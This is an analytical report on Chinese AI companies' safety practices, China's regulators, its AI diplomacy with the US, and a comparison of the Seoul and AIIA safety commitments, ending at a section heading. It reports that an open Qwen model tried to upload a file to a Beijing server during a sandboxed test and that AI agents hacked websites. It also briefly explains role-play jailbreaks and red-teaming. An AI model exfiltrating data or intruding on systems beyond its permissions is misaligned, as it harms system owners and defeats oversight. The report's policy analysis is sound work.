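# Chinese AI developers' safety practices and Beijing's safety diplomacy

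## The companies, the state bodies and the meaning of "safety"

China's most capable artificial intelligence models come from a small group of companies. Most are large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text and can answer questions, write computer code and, in recent versions, operate software on a user's behalf. China's government has made AI safety a theme of its diplomacy. In October 2023 Xi Jinping, president and head of the Chinese Communist Party, introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of principles that calls for AI to remain under human control at all times. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) found growing official concern about catastrophic risks but relatively little safety research from the leading Chinese companies. Most of the safety research came from universities.

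### The developers

A developer's control over a model after launch depends on whether it publishes the weights, the numerical parameters set in training that determine how the model answers. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford study of Chinese models (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), uses "open weights" for parameters that anyone may download, use and modify. People can use a closed model only through the developer's app or programming interface, where the developer can filter requests or cut off accounts, but it has no such control over weights that people have downloaded.

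DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, still held 67.4 percent of the company after it raised about 100 billion yuan in autumn 2026, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026). The Stanford researchers judged that DeepSeek achieved its early success with little or no direct state support. Its new shareholders, however, include the state-owned carriers China Mobile and China Telecom, along with Tencent, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng cements place as world's richest AI model creator*. DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 with its open-weight model R1, and its V4.1-Flash is also open.

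Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group that makes the Qwen models, has gone back and forth on whether to release the weights of its largest ones. In August 2026 it announced that it would open the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, a first for a series it had previously sold only as a service, according to OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*. Three months later it kept the successor, Qwen4-Max, closed, according to *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026). Alibaba still releases the weights of smaller Qwen4 models.

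Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai in English, came out of Tsinghua University and is funded by Alibaba, Tencent and state entities. It released GLM-4.5 with open weights in July 2025, and in November 2026 it launched GLM-5.4, which added visual understanding, according to Xinhua's *综述丨模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026). Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi, is also backed by Alibaba and Tencent. It used a staged release for Kimi K3.1 Pro, launching the model through its own service on October 23, 2026 and putting the weights up for download on November 4, according to CafeF's *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?* (2026).

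Tencent, the company behind WeChat, presented its Hy4 model on the day Moonshot opened Kimi's weights, and promised to open Hy4 without giving a date. MiniMax, which is listed in Hong Kong, made a similar promise for its flagship M4 in December, according to Global Times' *MiniMax unveils AI model for Chinese chips as domestic computing advances*. ByteDance, the developer of TikTok, makes the Doubao chatbot and video models such as Seedance 2.5, whose release Liu (2026) covered in *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements*. Meinhardt and colleagues count ByteDance among the large companies that also develop open models.

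The seven companies are rivals, but Tencent owns part of at least three of the others and Alibaba owns part of two. Similar behavior across the group is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the seven made wholly separate decisions.

### The state bodies

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has the most direct power over these companies, because they must file public chatbots with it before launch. Sheehan describes the CAC as the Party's main internet regulator. China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, places it directly under the Party's Central Propaganda Department. The CAC supervised online content before it regulated AI, and its first AI rules covered recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

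TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, writes the technical standards. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls it China's most influential AI standards body. Working under the CAC's supervision, it prepared the AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding risk document whose latest version came out on September 14, 2026, according to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026).

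Other bodies outside the CAC also work on AI governance. The industry ministry's think tank and test body, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), backs China's AI Industry Alliance (AIIA), through which 17 companies signed safety commitments in December 2024. The Ministry of Science and Technology's expert committee on AI governance called in 2021 for AI to remain under human control. Sheehan points out that this was soft law from a single ministry and did not necessarily represent the views of the Party leadership. He also describes several parts of the state as competing to lead on AI governance, so a statement from one agency may not commit the others.

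Leading Chinese institutions launched the newest body, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), at the French AI summit in February 2025. They presented it as China's counterpart to other countries' safety institutes, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). The foreign institutes test models for their governments. The two that matter most for Chinese models are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" in 2025.

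### One word for safety and security

That change of name would not have been visible in Chinese, which uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* explains that in English, safety refers to the prevention of harm in general, as in aviation, while security often implies an attacker. In Chinese writing on AI, *anquan* covers extreme risks from powerful systems, the cybersecurity of the models themselves, and the control of politically sensitive content. Sheehan translates it as "safety/security" where he cannot tell which meaning applies.

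The context often shows what *anquan* means. In its Third Plenum decision of July 2024, the Party leadership called for oversight systems to ensure the *anquan* of AI. The clause comes in a passage on public safety, after food and drug safety and the monitoring of biological risks, and the decision deals with AI-generated content elsewhere. Sheehan concludes that the leadership had large-scale threats to the public in mind, but he does not specify which ones.

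A standard that the CAC issued in March 2025, effective that November, suggests the opposite. It requires developers to test a model with at least 2,000 questions on 31 risks and to refresh the questions monthly. China Media Project notes that some of the risks match international practice, but that the list begins with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. A body central to the drafting helped produce sample questions, which treat human rights advocacy as a possible threat to state power.

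Observers have drawn opposite conclusions from this mixture. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the US developer Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that "China cares about the same safety risks as us." He was responding to a paper in which the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research lab backed by the city government, tested Chinese and Western models for the same hazards and left out political sensitivity. In reply, China Media Project stresses that a model cannot legally launch in China without passing the CAC's standards, whatever a laboratory chooses to study. This is strong evidence about what is compulsory, but much weaker evidence that Chinese scientists or officials are insincere about catastrophe, since a government can worry about both dissent and engineered pathogens.

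Two narrower terms avoid some of the confusion. Content safety means keeping a model from producing material that is illegal or politically forbidden in China. Frontier risk means severe harm that the most capable models could enable or cause, either by helping with biological, chemical or cyber attacks or through loss of control. Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside human direction in a way that people cannot promptly stop or reverse.

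### Three requests to a chatbot

In 2025 China Media Project asked three models for exchange programs that help preserve Uyghur culture. Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek's R1-0528 gave template answers about the government's care for all ethnic groups, while Alibaba's Qwen3 recommended some programs and praised state-sponsored ones. When Colville, in *_China_Chatbot_26*, asked the DeepSeek model five times, he got the template three times and a full, fairly neutral answer twice. The request tests content safety, and by the CAC's standards the two informative answers are unsafe. A foreign evaluator would probably rate those two as safe and the template answers as unsafe, if it scored them at all. Colville notes that Chinese companies add further controls to their own apps, so the same model may answer more freely when someone else hosts it.

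A user might also ask for a program that breaks into a company's network. Both English senses apply here, since the request comes from a possible attacker and the harm may fall on the public. Handling such requests is difficult because people who defend networks need much of the same knowledge. A developer can train the model to refuse them, but a user may then try a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to comply anyway, for instance by telling it to play an expert who would naturally explain the forbidden thing. Testing such tricks systematically is called red-teaming. Evaluators who do this report an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests with which the model complies.

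The other approach is to keep attack skills out of the model. Alibaba said publicly that it had kept training data on finding and fixing software flaws for Qwen4-Max and removed data aimed at attack skills. Moonshot deliberately limited its upgraded Kimi's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). This approach matters more when the weights are open, because anyone who has them can retrain the model to stop refusing, while adding a skill it never learned takes more work.

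Asking a model for a laboratory protocol to produce a dangerous pathogen is a test for frontier risk, and presumably no government would want the model to comply. But a protocol can do harm only if it is correct, and it matters mainly if the user could not have found it elsewhere. Evaluators therefore also run dangerous-capability tests, which measure what the model can do. Tencent reported that Hy4 scored 30.4 out of 100 on a test of designing biological experiments, clearly below the leading models, and that it had seen no sign of Hy4 making biological harm substantially easier. Alibaba reported something similar about Qwen4-Max and dangerous tasks generally, according to Kiến Thức's *Alibaba phát hành rộng rãi mô hình AI Qwen4-Max*. These are the companies' own findings, and a low score is little evidence of how well the developer would protect a more capable successor.

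A model can refuse to answer the Uyghur question and still write the malware, and a Chinese official could use the word *anquan* in judging either response. None of the three requests tests for loss of control. To test for that, evaluators have to give a model an ordinary task and access to tools, and watch whether it exceeds its permissions or hides what it has done.

Developers write about safety in two kinds of document. A safety framework covers a company's models in general and sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for, at what thresholds it acts, and how. Model documentation covers a particular model and may be a technical report, model card or system card. DeepSeek, for example, published a technical report two days after it launched R1, and a later peer-reviewed version came with 12 pages on safety.

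### From a statement to a tested model

A five-step scale runs from a speech in Beijing to a model that refuses the pathogen request: the state announces a safety measure, the company signs a commitment to it, the company publishes an account of it, the company carries it out, and tests confirm it. Alibaba's account of Qwen4-Max is at the third step. Reaching the fourth depends on whether the company removed the attack data, and outsiders who cannot see the training data have to take its word. The fifth would require an independent tester to give the model attack tasks and measure how far it gets.

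A company can take the steps in any order and skip some. It may sign a commitment and publish nothing, or test its models thoroughly without announcing it. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models from nine Chinese companies and found safety results for a specific model in 31 cases. The firm did not count general assurances of testing, and it accepted that companies could have run tests in private. Its count therefore covers only published results, and some of the other 96 percent of models may have been tested.

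A model may do well in independent safety tests for reasons that have nothing to do with the state. Companies with customers abroad have commercial reasons to be careful. Alibaba names HP and AstraZeneca as clients, and Singapore's national AI program chose Alibaba's Qwen3 as the base for its main language model. Research culture is another possible reason. Meinhardt and colleagues note that open release helps researchers gain credibility in the global AI community, and safety work could do the same. Motives are also hard to separate in the content of the tests themselves. Colville found a 2023 test question from Alibaba and Beijing Jiaotong University about Japan's discharge of nuclear wastewater from Fukushima, which could reflect environmental concern, the state's campaign against Japan at the time, or both.

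TC260 published its new framework in mid-September 2026. By October 11 the press was reporting SemiAnalysis's unflattering count. Moonshot launched the Kimi model with limited cyberattack ability on October 23. A few days later Cohere, a Canadian AI company, said that an open Qwen model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in a closed-off environment. Tencent announced in November that it had restricted Hy4's cybersecurity training to defense, and Alibaba followed on November 16. Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba, which compete with one another, thus made much the same announcement within four weeks. They may have responded to the framework, to bad publicity, to one another, or to a private word from an official. Cohere's accusation came too late to influence Moonshot. If Alibaba took the attack data out before the main training run, the September framework probably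 came too late to influence that decision, although its 2025 predecessor did not.

Content control shows what clear state influence looks like. The state has a written standard with a minimum number of questions, and a company that fails to satisfy the regulator cannot launch. The resulting behavior, such as the Uyghur template, is something foreign customers are unlikely to have requested. For frontier risk, comparable evidence would be a binding duty to test for dangerous capabilities, a launch that regulators blocked because a company had not done that testing, or a safeguard that a company adopted against its commercial interest soon after an official demand. Company documents that copy specific thresholds or categories from a state text would be weaker evidence, because copying wording takes little effort. A safeguard that appears only in the Chinese version of a product would suggest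 Beijing's influence, while one that appears only in the export version would suggest the influence of foreign buyers.

According to SemiAnalysis, China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users, and do not make developers assess risk by what a model can do. If that is right, a Chinese company that tests whether its model can help with pathogens is doing more than the published rules require. Officials could still be pressing for such tests in private, but outsiders would learn of it only from company insiders or the filings.

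## What Beijing says abroad about AI safety

Since 2023, Chinese leaders have said in almost every international statement on AI that people must stay in control of it. They have been less consistent about who should ensure this. In some statements they ask governments to act, and in a few they ask developers, but they don't say who should carry out many of the safety measures they propose.

### From the 2023 Initiative to the 2025 Action Plan

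Xi launched the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at a Beijing forum for the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure program. Under most of its provisions, governments should work through the United Nations, respect one another's sovereignty, and set up testing and assessment based on a system's risk. It also includes a request that research and development bodies make AI more explainable and predictable and keep it under human control at all times. The Initiative contains no procedure for checking whether the companies that build models comply, and no consequence if they do not.

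Two weeks later, at the first AI Safety Summit in Britain, China joined 27 other countries and the European Union in signing the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories warned that the most capable models could lead to serious, even catastrophic, harm, whether intended or not. They said developers of such models have a particularly strong responsibility for safety, including through testing and evaluation, and encouraged them to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities. The declaration is not binding, but its standard for companies is more specific than the one in Beijing's own Initiative.

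In January 2025 Ding Xuexiang, a Chinese vice premier, said of AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos that a driver cannot press the accelerator with confidence unless the brakes work. He warned against disorderly competition between countries and supported a central role for the UN, but he did not say who would develop the safety measures.

Premier Li Qiang, China's second-ranked official, opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July. He called for more international agreement on how to balance development with safety, and for AI that humans always control. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) found his main points very similar to those of his speech the year before, although the government did not publish his full remarks.

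The conference also released a Global AI Governance Action Plan with 13 proposals. Those on safety include risk assessments and emergency response, shared platforms for safety tests whose results countries would mutually recognize, a global framework for exchanging information about threats, ways to trace misuse, and safety guidelines for open-source communities. Companies would have to do much of this work, since they hold the models and can see how customers use them. But the plan came out in the conference's name rather than directly from the central government, and Concordia AI could not identify a government body in charge of implementing it. The conference included a ministerial meeting with more than 30 countries and international organizations. The official summary of that meeting put most weight on closing the gap in access to AI, and the meeting produced no immediate results.

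### Xi's 2026 speech and the World AI Cooperation Organization

In July 2026 Xi gave the conference's keynote, his first appearance there in person. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a Berlin think tank, wrote in a DigiChina *Forum* of specialists' comments on the speech that it contained his first known mention of loss of control over AI specifically. In January he had raised the same worry about future technologies in general at a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership group.

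Xi also distinguished between AI's "inherent and secondary risks", roughly those that arise within the technology and those that follow from its use. Arcesati reads this as a possible hint that he worries about flaws in how models are built, though she does not think the speech settles whether China's leaders share the concerns of foreign safety researchers. An essay published the day before in the Party's leading theory journal suggests a broader idea of human control that includes preserving people's judgment and power. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, noted that Xi gave safety a prominent place in his speech, whereas leaders used to leave it until near the end or mention it only briefly.

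Lu links the change to the progress of Chinese models. When they lagged, officials could treat the dangers of the most powerful systems as distant. Now that Chinese models are close to the frontier, a government that wants to lead on AI has to address its foreign audience's worries. She leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic.

Xi called for new laws and regulations, systems for monitoring technical risks, and emergency response mechanisms. These are tasks for governments, especially his own, and he seems to have asked little of companies directly. The speech could still change how companies behave. Samm Sacks of New America, a Washington think tank, attended the conference and described officials and academics choosing their words carefully to signal policy, which companies then interpret and may gain from following.

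Xi used the conference to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. When Li proposed such a body a year earlier, two of its three goals were about innovation and access to AI, and one was about coordinated governance. According to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), all 29 founding members are Global South countries, among which it counts Russia as well as Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa. Xi promised to help Global South countries build AI capacity, and China plans to offer about 5,000 training places through regional forums. He said AI development should not be a "solo performance by a single country", which The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) took as a reference to the United States.

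Johanna Costigan, DigiChina's editor-at-large, argued that Beijing was addressing countries without leading AI companies, which make up most of the world. These countries may worry more about being excluded from the technology than about its extreme risks. WAICO could still matter for safety, for instance by running the shared testing platforms in the Action Plan, but the promises made at its launch concern access and training.

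The CAC published its own initiative on the global governance of AI agents, models that carry out tasks with some independence. It includes a section on respecting countries' different approaches to governance. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 just before the conference opened, and DigiChina called the release seemingly coordinated. Chatham House argues that Beijing's bid to write the rules would make little progress without impressive Chinese models. The launch is some evidence that company decisions can align with diplomacy, but no evidence that Moonshot had adopted the safety part of Beijing's message.

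### The talks with Washington

China and the United States held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, in Lima, their presidents affirmed that humans must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks lapsed after Donald Trump returned to office, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026).

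Xi and Trump agreed to revive talks on AI at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. The Chinese foreign ministry afterwards spoke in general terms of promoting the development and governance of AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted something more specific, a protocol to stop non-state actors from getting hold of advanced models. The Chinese practice of publishing model weights makes that hard. Adopting Bessent's aim would have affected nearly every company in this field, but the ministry's statement, as quoted by Fudan University, contains nothing like it.

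The next talks were part of a trade negotiation. On September 20, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York to discuss trade and AI (The Korea Times, *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI*, 2026). China's commerce ministry later called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026).

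Later that week Xi made a state visit to Washington, where the presidents agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the dialogue is meant for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and that another round would be held in November. The White House gave a similar account but said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But two days after the announcement, Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reported, the foreign ministry repeated that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI.

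The incident channel is the most practical result so far, and its value depends on the details. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, investment fund founder Stephen Wu asked who sits at each end and whether the text defines an incident, which might be a stolen model, a break-in carried out with AI or a market crash. The article also describes the kind of event that could put the channel to use, in which agents built by the US developer OpenAI hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. If a Chinese company's agent did the same to an American target, Beijing could explain itself quickly only if the company told it what had happened. The announcement of the channel does not require companies to report such events to Beijing.

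*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent went further on November 10, saying he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Shared testing practices would directly affect developers. But this was an American expectation, and the Chinese descriptions of the dialogue mention only risks and benefits.

When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi told Trump that their countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to the Xinhua account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The fuller Chinese summary in HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump* adds that the two countries should improve communication and coordination to prevent security risks. The next day Bessent announced a more concrete commitment, saying the leaders had agreed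 that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The evidence for that understanding is Bessent's account. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it appears in no written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments have been most precise about human control in the military, through this understanding and the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. A commercial developer could honor both without changing how it trains or releases a chatbot.

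It is uncertain whether the formal round due in November took place, or what came of it. The Taiwanese outlet United Daily News reported beforehand that the two sides had set it for November 27 and were still settling the agenda and participants. The dialogue's future depends partly on trade, since the same officials handle both. The current trade truce expires on January 10, 2027, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), and a breakdown over trade could end the AI talks as well. Trump has also limited what the talks could achieve, telling Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

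### Five claims that a company could bear out or contradict

On September 15, 2026, reporters asked the foreign ministry about warnings from American AI researchers. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun urged stronger safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control". He said that China gives equal weight to development and security, and that it was improving its laws, policies and ethical rules to prevent misuse and make AI "safe, reliable and controllable". He also cited the new version of TC260's Governance Framework. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) quotes Guo mentioning companies once, without asking anything of them, when he said that "no single country or enterprise" could find effective solutions alone.

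Apart from the passages on the UN and the Global South, Beijing's statements mainly make five claims about AI that a developer's behavior could support or undermine.

| Claim | What would bear it out | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Humans stay in control of AI. | Developers test whether models exceed their permissions or hide what they have done, and hold back models that fail. | Developers launch agents without such tests, or in spite of bad results. |
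| Developers prevent misuse. | Models refuse dangerous requests even under jailbreaks, or lack the skills to fulfill them. | Models readily help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks. |
| Safeguards keep pace with capability. | Each stronger model gets at least as much safety work as the one before it. | Models grow more capable while safety work stays flat or shrinks. |
| Someone watches for risks and responds to emergencies. | Developers monitor their models after launch, report serious incidents and fix the cause. | Incidents come to light only through outsiders, and the product stays as it was. |
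| Countries and companies share what they learn about safety. | Developers publish their methods and results, or work with outside testers. | Developers keep their methods and results to themselves. |

Beijing's most frequent claim, about human control, is also the hardest to pin down. Arcesati notes that in Chinese policy "control" can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Chatham House argues that human control in China effectively means control by Party bodies such as the CAC. The table uses a narrower meaning, that people can direct a system, stop it and find out what it has done. Beijing's references to AI getting out of control make sense only if officials at least partly mean this, because the Party could not control a model that its operators had lost control of.

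Outsiders can at least partly check the claims about control and misuse by testing the models themselves. For the other three, they depend mostly on what companies disclose. If a company discloses nothing about those three, that is weak evidence against it.

All five claims are loose. Chinese leaders have named no threshold, meaning a level of dangerous capability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. A company could therefore find that its model makes it easier to design a pathogen, release the model anyway, and still call it "safe, reliable and controllable". The 2023 Initiative and the Action Plan both call for testing but don't require it before release. Chinese leaders also haven't required developers to publish the results, which leaves foreign governments with little to verify. The Bletchley Declaration, which China signed, at least encourages developers to be open about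 such matters.

Beijing can reasonably reply that diplomacy is aimed at other states, while domestic rules set companies' duties. A foreign ministry spokesperson does not regulate Alibaba, and Guo pointed to China's laws when he described how the country prevents misuse. American diplomacy is no different, since the September agreement put no duties on OpenAI either. Chinese regulators have also written exacting test requirements for content control without mentioning them at summits.

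The reply is persuasive about where to look, but it helps Beijing only if the domestic rules contain the missing duties, and they appear to contain few for frontier risk. Lu writes in DigiChina that China currently concentrates on the safety of applications and imposes modest requirements on foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which applications run. SemiAnalysis describes the binding rules in a similar way. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, expects this to change soon after Xi's speech, with more testing of capabilities before release and stricter limits on what Chinese companies may put out. Arcesati is less sure of the direction and thinks Xi's attention could lead to more technical safety research, or to tighter regulation of the industry. More research would probably show up in what the companies publish, but tighter regulation might not.

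## The safety commitments of 2024 and who kept them

Only governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, but in 2024 developers could sign two sets of safety commitments themselves. The British and South Korean governments organized the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments) in May, and China's AI Industry Alliance (AIIA) issued its Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments in December. Both are voluntary and have no penalty for companies that break them. Most leading Chinese developers signed only the AIIA commitments, which do not require a company to decide what level of danger would stop it from releasing a model.

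### Who signed

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the sixteen that agreed to the Seoul commitments on May 21, 2024. In the UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, called it "imperative" to prioritize robust safety measures. Singer (2025) reports in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the organizers had also approached other Chinese companies, and thinks their absence did not necessarily show a lack of interest.

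MiniMax and 01.AI, an open-model start-up founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, joined the commitments on February 7, 2025. Signatories had to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit, which began the following Monday, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2025). As of June 2026, the UK government's official list, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), showed no later additions.

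Seventeen companies were the first to sign the AIIA commitments. *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), the English version in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, lists them by their registered names, so DeepSeek appears as "DeepQuest", MiniMax as "Shanghai Xiyu", and ByteDance through its subsidiary Volcano Engine.

| Developer | Seoul commitments | AIIA commitments |
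|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | May 2024 | December 2024 |
| MiniMax | February 2025 | December 2024 |
| 01.AI | February 2025 | December 2024 |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | December 2024 |
| Alibaba | Not signed | December 2024 |
| Tencent | Not signed | December 2024 |
| ByteDance | Not signed | December 2024 |
| Moonshot | Not signed | Not among the first 17 |

The other ten were Baidu, Huawei, iFlytek, SenseTime, Megvii, Fourth Paradigm, Ant Group, the security firm 360, China Mobile, and China Telecom's AI subsidiary. CAICT's *AI Safety Governance Research Report*, published in January 2026, put the total at 22. It did not name the five newcomers, so Moonshot may be one of them.

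### How the Chinese text came about

CAICT drafted the commitments and published them through the AIIA, which works under the industry ministry's guidance. Singer found some wording identical to the Seoul text and believes the Chinese drafters drew on it directly. He says Chinese policymakers often launch a domestic version of an idea before joining the international one, because ideas with Chinese roots have more legitimacy at home. He hoped more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul commitments in Paris. MiniMax and 01.AI did, but the larger developers did not.

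The alliance's voluntary pledges have led to regulation before. In 2019 and 2020 its working groups, led by CAICT officials, wrote recommendations and a joint pledge on industry self-discipline. Singer considers this work the foundation of China's later rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The 2024 commitments could also lead to regulation, and CAICT has begun work on an industry standard for how companies organize themselves and control AI risk.

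### The two texts side by side

The table uses the numbering from the full Seoul text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) and from the AIIA's six commitments. Seoul entries without a number come from a list of good practices in the preamble.

| Subject | Seoul commitments | AIIA commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on risk | Set thresholds at which severe risk becomes intolerable, explain the choice and give examples (II) | Define "realistic safety risk baselines" (I) |
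| Safeguards | Explain how safeguards will keep risk within the thresholds (III) | Outline how the company identifies and reduces risk (I) |
| Crossing a limit | Follow a set procedure and, in the extreme, do not develop or deploy the model (IV) | No equivalent |
| Testing | Assess risk before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training (I); red-team for severe and novel threats, internally and externally | Red-team before every release or update; for large models, concentrate on reasoning and on reliability in fields such as health care, finance and law (II) |
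| Improvement | Keep investing in better risk assessment and safeguards (V) | A general promise to keep improving (preamble) |
| Responsibility | Assign roles and resources (VI) | Name a leader and set up a specialized team (I) |
| Training and user data | No equivalent | Detect poisoned training data, encrypt operational data and control access to it (III) |
| Infrastructure | Protect unreleased weights against hackers and insiders | Monitor systems, test their defenses and prepare for incidents (IV) |
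| Open release | No specific duty | Take "appropriate" safety measures (I) |
| Public information | Publish a safety framework and report on how the company carries it out (VII) | Disclose safety measures and each model's abilities, limits and potential risks (V) |
| Outsiders | Explain what part governments, academics and others play in assessing risk (VIII) | No equivalent |
| Research | Prioritize research on societal risks | Study risks such as uncontrollable behavior in agents and robots (VI) |

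The texts differ most in what a company must do after a bad test result. A Seoul signatory must decide beforehand what would be intolerable, such as a model that gives a novice substantial help with a pathogen. It must explain that threshold publicly, make it clear enough that someone could tell whether a model has crossed it, and withhold the model if no safeguard can reduce the risk enough. An AIIA signatory sets its own baseline, which it need not publish, and the text does not specify what follows if a model fails to meet it. Such a company could find a serious biological risk, mention it in the service agreement and release the model, arguably without breaking any of the six commitments.

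The AIIA text also omits several smaller Seoul commitments. Its signatories do not promise to bring in external testers, reward outsiders who report flaws, or protect unreleased weights from theft. They do not promise to share sensitive findings with their government either, although this may matter less in China because of the CAC's filing rules. The text also leaves out labels on AI-generated content, but CAICT lists them among the steps Chinese services must take to comply with regulation.

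The AIIA commitments are stricter in other respects. Their provisions on data and infrastructure are more detailed, and companies promise to test models before each update as well as before the first release. Singer highlights the provision on open-source releases, where Chinese companies are especially competitive. But each company decides which measures are "appropriate".

The Seoul commitments apply only to frontier models, defined as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A Chinese signatory whose models trailed the best could argue that few of the duties applied to it yet. That argument has weakened as Chinese models have approached the frontier. AIIA signatories cannot make this argument, because their commitments cover AI models in general.

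Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted to reassure companies after its earlier crackdown on the technology industry. This is plausible, but it is his inference. CAICT's January 2026 report says the Seoul signatories promised to complete specified tests before release. It does not mention the thresholds or the promise to withhold a dangerous model, so readers who knew the Seoul commitments only from this report would not notice what the Chinese version lacks.

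China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) takes a more skeptical view. It notes that 10 of the 17 signatories had input into the CAC's content-control standards, and infers that "safety" in the pledge probably means, above all, the Party's political security. The commitments themselves do not mention political content, and most of their detail concerns data protection, reliability and cybersecurity. But the testing clause lends the skeptical view some support. Signatories promise to red-team their models without saying for which dangers, so a company could meet that promise largely with the questions that the CAC already requires.

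### What 18 companies disclosed

In July 2025, seven months after the first signatures, 18 companies described on a website hosted by CAICT how they were carrying out the AIIA commitments. The disclosures contain 43 practices, sorted under the six commitments. According to CAICT, they cover the structure of safety teams, risk management plans, safety baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency response.

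This is more follow-up than many voluntary pledges receive, but it is thin. If every company had reported one practice for each commitment, there would be 108 entries, or six per company. The actual average is fewer than two and a half. Unless single entries covered several commitments, most companies left some out. The items CAICT lists also describe procedures, so an outsider can learn that a company has a red-teaming method but not what the testers asked, how often the model complied, or whether anyone delayed a launch as a result.

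CAICT acknowledged this gap in January 2026, half a year after the companies made their statements. It wrote that the industry could in future use testing, controlled trials and cooperation with third parties to check that disclosures were true and that the practices worked. CAICT already tests Chinese models and involves companies in those tests through the AIIA. But *ChinAI*, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, notes in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* that CAICT anonymizes most of the results. Readers therefore usually cannot compare what a company disclosed with how its model performed.

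CAICT also works closely with the companies whose claims it would have to verify. In its report, it thanks Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and China Mobile, all signatories, for their guidance and support. These ties may help CAICT learn things the companies would not tell an outsider, but they make it a poor substitute for an independent auditor.

One passage in the report is weak evidence that no signatory had published limits on frontier risk. To illustrate how a company can set firm limits, CAICT describes Alibaba's compliance requirements on personal information, content safety, model safety and intellectual property. For frontier risk, its example is OpenAI, which grades its models on dangerous capabilities and does not deploy those above a certain level of risk. CAICT runs the disclosure website and would have had good reason to cite a Chinese example if a signatory had published one. It may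 simply have preferred the best-known case, but the omission is consistent with the commitments, which never required such thresholds.

### Was DeepSeek missing from a second round?

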